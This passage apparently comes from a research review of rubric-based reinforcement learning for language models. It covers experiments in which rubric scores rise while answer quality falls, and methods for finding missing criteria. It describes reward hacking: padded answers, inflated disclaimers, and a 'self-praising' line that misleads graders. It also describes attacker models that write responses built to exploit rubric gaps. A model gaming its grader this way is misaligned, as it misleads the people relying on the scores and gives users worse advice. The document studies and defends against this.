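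Jargon could also spread under Rubric J if plain explanations take up space that the model could use to earn points. But even if every reply contained unexplained jargon, the uncaught severity would be only 400, compared with 1,600 if every reply called an unsafe painkiller safe.

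## What training on incomplete rubrics did to response quality

In theory, training on an incomplete rubric can make responses better or worse, and experiments published in 2026 found both. Medical answers got worse by most measures, creative and practical writing got better, and the result in science depended on which model judged the responses. Gaps in the rubrics, grader error and adding up points each explain part of the harm.

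### Higher rubric scores, lower quality

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics written by language models. They made two comparisons to separate grader error from gaps in the rubric, one of which kept the rubric fixed and changed the grader. Whenever the model started to earn credit for a criterion, they checked whether three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, all three rejected 39 percent of new credit early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

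In the other comparison, the same three models judged answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Grader error can't easily explain this reversal, because the same models judged both times. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

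| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Grader error also lowered response quality considerably. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points instead of about 1. In a parallel experiment on science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Better grading therefore removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. Grader error probably still caused some of the remaining loss, since GPT-OSS-120B also gave credit that the stronger models rejected.

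Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal using a different grader during training. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, chose the trained model's answers in only 3.1 percent of medical comparisons and 38.6 percent of science comparisons.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. Both teams used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, under which the judge counts false claims and rates a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. When Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions on models they had trained with modified rewards, one model's win rate against the untrained model rose from 14.3 to 65.2 percent. The reversal might have been much smaller under those instructions, but they didn't report a result for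 the ordinary rubric-trained model.

### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that quality fell because the rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward a response for containing something accounted for 90.2 percent of the points, while those that require it to avoid something or be free of errors accounted for 8.6 percent. The rest fit neither group.

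About half of the points were for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A criterion like this checks only that fact, so a response that gets it right and adds three false claims still earns full credit on that criterion.

During training, the model's score on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the criteria about correctness and what to avoid fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the score rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

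Longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01).

On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5 percent of its points are for avoiding things or being correct. But balance can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the model had trained on the same lopsided rubrics as before and the judges saw no rubric. The difference more likely comes from the prompts.

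A direct test requires changing the reward and training again, as Ryu and colleagues did. In one version, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct. In another, they gave more weight to the existing criteria about what to avoid. Two further versions split the answer into sentences and calculated the share that are both necessary and correct. If $P$ is that share and $R$ is the ordinary rubric score, the reward is

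$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This average stays low if either number is low. An answer gets 0.32 if its rubric score is 0.8 but only a fifth of its sentences are necessary and correct, while an answer with 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

| Reward in medical training | Win rate against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
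| More weight on what to avoid | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Combined with a sentence check, where the grader judges necessity directly | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Combined with a sentence check, where necessity depends on the criteria each sentence helps to meet | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria had almost no effect, even though as written they cover every false or needless sentence. One likely reason is that they are all-or-nothing. If every answer in a group of 16 has at least one needless sentence, they all fail that criterion, and the answer with the fewest needless sentences gets no more reward from it than the rest. The sentence check measures the same two qualities but rewards each improvement. It also makes up much more of the reward than two criteria in a long list do, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

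The 68.0 percent is somewhat inflated because the new reward favors the same qualities that the judge's instructions emphasize. The method behind it also has a drawback when a rubric has gaps, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps meet a criterion. If no criterion in the warfarin rubric mentions painkillers, a correct warning about ibuprofen counts as padding, and training discourages it.

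### The same criteria without the adding up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* challenges the idea that missing criteria cause all of the harm. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and measured both the usual HealthBench score and a second HealthBench score, based on criteria that physicians agreed on and that played no part in training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

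The usual score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One of those criteria is that the response should not bury the emergency referral in a long or unclear answer.

The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria, without changing the criteria's wording. They sorted the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. An answer could no longer make up for missing the most important criterion in a group by meeting the easy ones. They also tried having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score. The table compares these changes with several others, each averaged over three training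 runs.

| Change to the reward | Score on physicians' criteria | Share of the 28.1-point loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (points added up) | 26.0 | – |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 38% |
| One criterion added, points still added up | 34.2 | 29% |
| One overall score and the added criterion | 44.1 | 64% |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 4% |
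| More weight on critical criteria, less on trivial ones | 25.3 | None |

Grouping the criteria, without adding new ones, recovered about a third of the loss. The grouped rubric has the same gaps as the original, so missing criteria can't account for that third. The pattern was similar for a model twice the size, whose score fell from 62.5 to 29.5 and recovered 11.4 points with grouping. The paper's recommended method also rewrites each group and adds conditions under which the group fails, but the smaller model scored only 36.8 with it.

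Adding up points may not fully explain that third, because grouping also changes the grader's task. A grader that must decide whether an answer meets a whole group of criteria may read more strictly than one that judges each criterion separately, so some of the improvement could come from fewer grading errors.

The added criterion shows that gaps in the rubric matter too. It required the answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Alone, it recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping. Combining it with an overall score recovered 18.1 points, close to the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that they fix largely different problems. The test favors the added criterion, though, because that criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

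The paper treats length as a symptom rather than a cause, because answers that were 42 percent shorter scored almost no better. But those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so the experiment doesn't rule out length as a cause.

The harm also came early. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. If the incomplete objective helped at first, as it can in theory, the benefit was too brief to appear in the results.

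### Testing a reward before training

The edits described in the previous section suggest that the score fell because naming an item raised the reward, while deleting the key advice barely lowered it. When the criteria were in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3 points), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points. Grouping seems to have removed the reward for padding without increasing the reward for good advice.

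Deleting the advice may lower the reward only slightly because the untrained model's answers already fail most groups and have few points to lose. Grader error is another possible reason. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. Removing a piece of advice can therefore leave the reward unchanged even if the rubric has a criterion for it.

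### Where training helped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges from different model families compared 300 pairs of answers in each area without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored answers on four general criteria: whether they address the main request first, suit the user's situation, avoid needless material, and separate established claims from uncertain ones.

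| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on the four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The preferences exclude ties and pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. In writing, the score on the four criteria rose after training, and both judges preferred the trained model. In dialogue, both judges also preferred the trained model, GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly, but the score on the four criteria fell, mostly because of needless material.

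The judges disagreed completely about the science answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently judged the extra content worth the length while GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged needless material in at least 99 percent of the trained answers it preferred. Whether training harmed the science answers therefore depends on how much a reader values completeness.

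Tests of the reward before training partly predicted this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it by 0.8 in science. But adding correct material that no criterion required raised it substantially in every domain, including by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing. This suggests that writing should have suffered nearly as much as medicine, but it improved, and the paper does not settle why. Perhaps a model can work extra material into a story, while in a medical answer such material distracts from what the patient should do.

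The rubrics also differ between areas. Science questions had an average of 7.5 criteria, some with penalties, while the other areas had 27 to 32, all positive. Four areas are too few to tell how much of the difference in harm comes from the task and how much from the rubric's structure.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a fix that ignores a random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable, and the method draws a new selection at the next step. A formulaic trick that satisfies one general criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time.

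The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to new prompts against the full rubrics. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising and reached 72 percent. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training.

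| Share of criteria dropped at each step | Difficult HealthBench prompts | ResearchQA (research questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| 20% | 28.7% | – |
| 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 28.5% | – |
| 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 60% | 27.7% | – |

Dropping criteria during training barely changed the best score a model reached, but it slowed the later decline. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria dropped and 16.4 points with half of them dropped at each step.

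The gain on ResearchQA is fairly convincing. The HealthBench differences could be chance, because they are small and nearly every setting had only one training run. In one of the few repeated settings, a smaller model with half of the criteria dropped scored 23.1 percent in one run and 26.2 percent in the other, a larger difference than any in the HealthBench column. The paper suggests that dropping 60 percent of the criteria fails because the rest no longer cover all aspects of quality, but the evidence is a single run that scored half a point below the run without dropout.

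The results also provide little evidence about gaps in the rubrics. Claude and GPT-4o-mini graded against the same criteria, so the difference between their scores mainly measures how generously GPT-4o-mini grades. A flaw that no criterion covers would affect neither score. Dropping half of the criteria at each step also differs from training on a rubric that is missing half of its criteria. Because the selection keeps changing, every criterion counts at some point, and on average each one keeps its share of the points.

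### What the experiments leave unproved

Models made nearly all the judgments of quality. Physicians wrote the held-out criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether answers met them. On a test set with physicians' verdicts, its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, its score was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician, which is a concern because training made the answers much longer. When the judge came from the same family as the training grader, the measured loss on the physicians' criteria was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. A blind comparison by clinicians of answers from before and after training would be better evidence than any of these scores.

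The trained models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters in the experiments that measured overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only to study grader error, which grew at about the same rate at every size. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes in the material it adds, so its longer answers would be tedious but not wrong. It might also be better at finding what the rubric doesn't check.

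No published experiment appears to have deleted a known share of a rubric's criteria, trained a model on the rest and measured the effect on quality. This is the most important gap for anyone who wants to use a coverage estimate. Gunjal and colleagues came close by removing whole classes of criteria before training. Keeping only the essential criteria led to worse results, while removing the criteria about pitfalls made little difference. They also found that training on rubrics a model wrote with a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for rubrics written without one. The rubrics written without a reference answer probably miss more, but they may also contain more mistakes, and the study didn't measure their coverage. HealthBench also mostly rewards responses for what they include, so it is poorly suited to detecting the harm that Mahmoud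 and colleagues found.

A direct test would start with rubrics that cover nearly all the flaws experts list. Researchers would delete, say, a quarter, a half or three quarters of the criteria once, before training, and keep the grader and the method of combining points the same. They would need several training runs at each level, because single runs can differ by 3 points. They would also need experts to judge the answers without seeing any rubric. The choice of criteria to delete would matter too, since deleting criteria about what to avoid may do more harm than deleting criteria worth the same number of points about what to include.

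## Measuring coverage on responses optimized against the rubric

When a developer trains a model against a rubric, a coverage rate measured beforehand describes responses that the model will soon stop writing. Training makes the flaws that the rubric catches rarer, because responses containing them lose points, but the flaws it misses may stay as common as before, or spread if they come with something that earns points. The unchanged rubric then catches a smaller share of the flaws that remain.

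### How coverage drifts

In the earlier example, two physicians listed 160 equally severe flaws, and the criteria caught 96 of them. Suppose those flaws came from 80 replies. The table shows four invented outcomes of training on the same rubric.

| | Caught flaws per reply | Uncaught flaws per reply | All flaws per reply | Flaw coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 60% |
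| Caught flaws halve | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 43% |
| Caught flaws halve, uncaught flaws grow by half | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Both kinds halve | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Both kinds double | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 60% |

When only the caught flaws halve, the responses improve, but coverage falls to 43 percent because training has removed flaws that the rubric covers. When uncaught flaws also grow by half, the increase cancels two thirds of the improvement. The last two outcomes leave coverage at 60 percent, although one halves the number of flaws and the other doubles it. Doubling is plausible, since the answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment nearly tripled in length and longer answers contained more false claims. A coverage study should therefore report caught and uncaught flaws per response alongside the coverage rate, weighted by severity if some flaws are worse than others.

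*Chasing the Tail* offers evidence that a rubric works less well on better responses. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and the researchers checked how often a rubric favored the same response in a pair as a judge model that compared the two directly. The rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2 percent of pairs from a weak model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3 percent of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as disagreements, so part of the drop may come from pairs of strong responses that met the same criteria. The drop fits the pattern that drift would produce, though agreement with a judge doesn't measure flaw coverage.

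Training can also create flaws that ordinary responses rarely have. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one reported in earlier work, "self-praising", in which the model adds a line such as "The following advice is the most relevant" and the grader often treats the claim as true. An expert who read only the untrained model's responses might never see this flaw.

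The same paper derives a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead training. It assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of them in the rubric and the rest missing. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which training would change the model if the reward included every criterion, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. Then

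$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; G \sum_{j \text{ missing}} |w_j|$$

where $G$ depends on the model and not on the rubric. The limit grows with the total weight of the missing criteria, not with their share, which is another reason to report amounts. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit, with the standard deviation of the missing part of the score in place of the total weight. A missing criterion that every response meets therefore does no harm at that moment. It starts to matter when responses begin to differ on it, and training can bring that about.

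### A protocol for optimized responses

To measure drift, a tester needs responses that have been optimized against the rubric. Best-of-$n$ selection is one way to get them, and it takes less compute than training. The tester samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the untrained model and keeps the one with the highest rubric score. Raising $n$ from 1 to 4, 16 and 64 increases the optimization pressure.

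Selecting the best of 16 replies per prompt would distinguish the two invented rubrics, which have equal coverage on ordinary replies. Rubric P gave points for any statement about whether painkillers are safe with warfarin. One reply in ten had such a statement, and half of the statements were wrong. If the points always rank such a reply above those without one, the best of $n$ replies has a statement with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, and a wrong one with half that probability. Dangerous advice then appears in 5 percent of the selected replies when $n$ is 1, 17 percent when $n$ is 4, and 41 percent when $n$ is 16. Under Rubric J, jargon doesn't affect the score, so it appears in 20 percent of the selected replies for every $n$.

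Best-of-$n$ selection can only choose among responses the untrained model already writes. A habit that appears in one response in 10,000 has a 0.6 percent chance of turning up among 64 samples, but training can reward it until it becomes common. The tester should therefore also collect responses from successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some of these should be early, because much of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

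Every stage should use the same prompts, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison, and none of the prompts should appear in training. The training grader should select the responses, since the policy will exploit the grader's mistakes as well as the gaps in the rubric. Experts then list flaws as described earlier, reading the responses in shuffled order without knowing which checkpoint or value of $n$ produced each one, though length may reveal some of this. Flaws are also easier to overlook in long responses, so experts need reading time in proportion to length.

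The tester plots caught and uncaught flaws per response as two lines against $n$ or the training step. If the caught line falls and the uncaught line stays level, training is removing the flaws the rubric catches and adding no others, regardless of the rate. If the uncaught line rises faster than the caught line falls, further training adds more flaws than it removes. The experts' lists then show which criteria to add. A second measurement has to use new optimized responses, because the revised rubric will cover the flaws that prompted the revision.

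With 40 prompts, four values of $n$ and three later checkpoints, there are 280 responses to read. If two physicians each spent 15 minutes on every response, the reading would cost $3,360 at the $24 an hour assumed earlier, though very long answers could double that.

Another check takes less work and can run throughout training. The developer keeps some criteria, perhaps a random fifth, out of the reward but still has the grader score them. If the score on the training criteria keeps rising while the score on the reserved ones stalls or falls, as the score on physicians' criteria did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training criteria without improving in other ways. Reserved criteria are weaker evidence when the same person wrote both sets, because neither set will cover a flaw that person never thought of.

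### Rubricon's two probes

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training by having a model write responses that exploit them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) presents an automated method for writing rubrics that includes two such probes.

A model writes the weakest plausible response that still satisfies every criterion in the negative probe, and the response a careful expert would write while satisfying every criterion in the completeness probe. After either probe, a reviewer model reads the prompt and response, but not the rubric, and lists what is wrong or missing. Another step discards the items the rubric already covers and turns the rest into new criteria.

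One HealthBench user in rural Nigeria asked whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, was available in the village. The negative probe led to a criterion that untrained people should not inject the drug even if a pharmacy sells it. The completeness probe led to one about naming local places to ask, such as a primary health care center.

The full method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then adds criteria in four steps, the last two of which are the probes, and then removes criteria that seem misleading. To evaluate the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues scored responses from eight models with each rubric and with an expert's rubric for the same task, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The table gives the average correlation over four benchmarks.

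| After this step | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Adding requirements stated in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probe | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The probes account for 0.033 of the 0.044 total gain, and most of that comes from the negative probe. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Merging all five drafts produced 103 criteria per rubric, compared with an average of 32 in the finished rubrics, but a correlation of only 0.402, so having more criteria doesn't by itself explain the higher correlation.

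The researchers always ran the steps in the same order instead of removing one probe at a time, as in a true ablation, so the completeness probe might have found more if it had run first. The negative probe's gain was 0.054 on the law and finance tasks of PRBench but between 0.011 and 0.023 on the other three benchmarks. Because the standard is another rubric, finding a gap that the expert also left does not raise the correlation.

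Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts. The model scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria for 500 new prompts when trained with Rubricon's rubrics, and 0.708 when trained with the best competitor's. They didn't train on rubrics made without the probes, and nobody compared the answers without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether probing prevents the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

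The reviewer's instructions limit what the probes can find by ruling out complaints about tone, style, formatting, and missing caveats for situations the user didn't describe. A reviewer who followed them would probably not object to a reply about warfarin that didn't mention painkillers, because the patient hadn't mentioned any.

The removal step may even reopen gaps, because it discards criteria that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. For a HealthBench prompt about a friend whose throat was swelling after eating peanuts, the method dropped a criterion against risky advice, such as telling the friend to walk or run. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future responses are unlikely to have such flaws, which is reasonable for a rubric that ranks models. In training, however, the criterion can help prevent such flaws. It hardly affects which responses GRPO favors while all of them meet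 it, but it would affect that choice if the flaw appeared.

### Other ways to find missing criteria

RubricArmor, another method from October 2026 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*), checks that each attack works. An attacker model writes a response that meets every criterion but fails the task. The grader must give it full marks, and a judge model that hasn't seen the rubric must confirm that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the response now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

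Rubrics improved more when the attacker wrote out a flawed response than when it only described possible defects. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt favored the better response in 70.1 percent of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. This rose to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described defects, and to 77.1 percent with the full method. It was 72.8 percent when the attacker wrote a response that met the criteria but had no deliberate defects, and no judge checked it.

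OnlineRubrics, the method Rezaei and colleagues published in October 2025, uses the policy's own responses during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The model describes differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which become part of the reward before the next update. This makes it possible to detect a new habit in the policy's responses as it emerges.

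*Chasing the Tail* (September 2025) derives new criteria from the best available responses. The researchers collect answers from models stronger than the policy, pick the two with the highest rubric scores, and have GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to distinguish them. Repeating this several times concentrates the revisions on differences between excellent answers, where a wrong reward does the most damage.

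| Method | Measure | Original rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Pairs in which the rubric favors the better response | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| RubricArmor | Score on physicians' criteria after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.6% | 32.2% |
| OnlineRubrics | Wins on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| OnlineRubrics | The same wins, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
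| Chasing the Tail | Wins over Qwen3-8B on medical questions | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Chasing the Tail | Wins over Qwen3-8B on finance questions | 37.2% | 49.6% |

The gains in this table can't be ranked because the starting points differ. OnlineRubrics started with human-written rubrics, while the other two started with model-written ones. Adjusting for length also shrinks OnlineRubrics' gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, or 3.5 in a version that always compares the policy with the starting model. Yang and colleagues tested two of the methods under the same conditions. The *Chasing the Tail* procedure favored the better response in 74.0 percent of pairs, 3.1 percentage points less than RubricArmor.

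RubricArmor didn't use the physicians' criteria in the table for writing rubrics or for training, so the improvement on them is a useful example of a check with reserved criteria. The improvement also appeared with two other models. It doesn't show that the answers were better overall, because answers can gain on HealthBench criteria and still get worse.

*Chasing the Tail* comes closest to showing a delay in the drift itself. Models trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics revised with several varied pairs held their gains much longer. Slower growth in flaws the rubric misses would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't count flaws.

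Using only the best responses may yield fewer criteria about what to avoid. When the researchers sorted the revisions by type, pairs from the weaker of two models supplied 56.5 percent of the new penalties and prohibitions, and pairs from the stronger one supplied 43.5 percent. A shortage of such criteria may explain much of the harm in medical training, so a developer probably needs criteria from both models' pairs.

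### When a revised rubric yields a better model

A plausible new criterion can still make a rubric worse. Training a model on each version would settle the matter, but that is too expensive to do for every revision. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, published in July 2026, prove that under certain conditions the untrained model's responses are enough to tell which rubric is better. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

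- The untrained model has some chance of writing a response that meets every criterion, whichever rubric applies.
- The trained model always meets every criterion in its rubric.
- Among all models that do so, training finds the one closest to the untrained model, as measured by KL divergence.

Training then stops the model from writing responses that fail a criterion and leaves the relative proportions of the others unchanged. The revised rubric therefore produces a better model exactly when the untrained model's responses that pass it are better, on average, than those that pass the original rubric. Quality must be measured independently of both rubrics.

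If the revision adds one criterion, the gain in average quality is

$$(1 - p)\,\Delta$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses passing the original rubric that also meet the new criterion, and $\Delta$ is the difference in average quality between those that meet it and those that don't. Suppose 95 percent of the warfarin replies that pass the original rubric don't call ibuprofen safe. If those replies average 0.8 in quality and the rest average 0.3, adding a criterion that rejects replies calling ibuprofen safe raises the average quality of passing replies by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

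A second theorem covers models that still fail some criteria after training. It assumes that training raises the share of responses that pass every criterion to at least $\alpha$, the same for both rubrics, while changing the model as little as possible. The revised rubric must be no easier for the untrained model to pass, which is always true if the revision only adds a criterion. Responses that pass the original rubric must be at least as good as the untrained model's average. $\alpha$ must also be higher than the share of the untrained model's responses that pass the revised rubric, because otherwise training changes nothing and the two models are equally good.

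Ordinary rubric training doesn't fit these assumptions well. It gives partial credit, so a model can earn a high reward without ever meeting all the criteria. The theorem also assumes that an uncaught mistake stays as common as it was among the untrained model's passing responses. If further training made the ibuprofen mistake appear in half of all responses, the missing criterion would cause a loss of 0.25, ten times what the formula predicts.

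The practical method tests each proposed criterion with two pairs of responses. In one pair, a model writes a response that meets the criterion and then edits a copy so that it doesn't. In the other, it writes a strong response that fails the criterion and edits a copy to meet it. The criterion stays only if a judge model prefers the response that meets it in both pairs. The second pair is meant to remove needless demands, such as requiring two separate reasoning steps in an answer about which number is prime.

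Harmful criteria were much easier to detect from their effect on responses than from the rubric's text. When a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40 percent of the time from the text and 91 percent of the time from responses.

### Limits of model-written probes

The models that attack and review a rubric may share the policy's factual errors. In RubricArmor, a single model plays every role except the grader, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models, so a flaw it couldn't recognize would change neither the rubrics nor its verdicts. If all the models treated ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, the attacker wouldn't exploit the mistake, the reviewer wouldn't list it, and the policy would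 keep making it. Mixing model families helps only where their mistakes differ. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, but the experts would learn more by also reading responses optimized against those rubrics.

A probe is also limited to the responses the prober can write. RubricArmor's accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then leveled off, which Yang and colleagues describe as convergence, but it may only mean that this attacker could find no new attacks. Each attack draws only on earlier attempts at the same prompt, whereas the policy in their training runs wrote about 48,000 responses and could apply a trick learned on one prompt to all the others. A successful attack shows that a gap exists but not how often the policy will exploit it, so the failure rate of attacks is not an estimate of flaw coverage.

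New criteria give the grader more chances to err. For example, Rubricon added a criterion to the lidocaine rubric that forbade promoting brand names. The grader failed a response on this criterion in one of three readings, although the response had only mentioned Xylocaine as another name for the drug. Errors may be most common on technical criteria, since every grader that Rezaei and colleagues tested agreed less with people on expert questions than on general ones.

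Whether a new criterion is worth the noise it adds depends on how much responses differ on it. Suppose a grader gets 10 percent of its verdicts wrong at random, and response X truly meets one more of 20 equally weighted criteria than response Y. X's measured lead then averages 0.8 criteria, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Adding ten criteria that both responses meet leaves the average lead at 0.8 and raises the standard deviation to 2.3. If X instead meets one more of the new criteria than Y does, the average lead doubles to 1.6, which more than makes up for the noise. This suggests that a developer should drop trivial criteria that every response meets. But the rubric should include a criterion against a dangerous mistake even if no response fails it yet, because training may produce responses that do.
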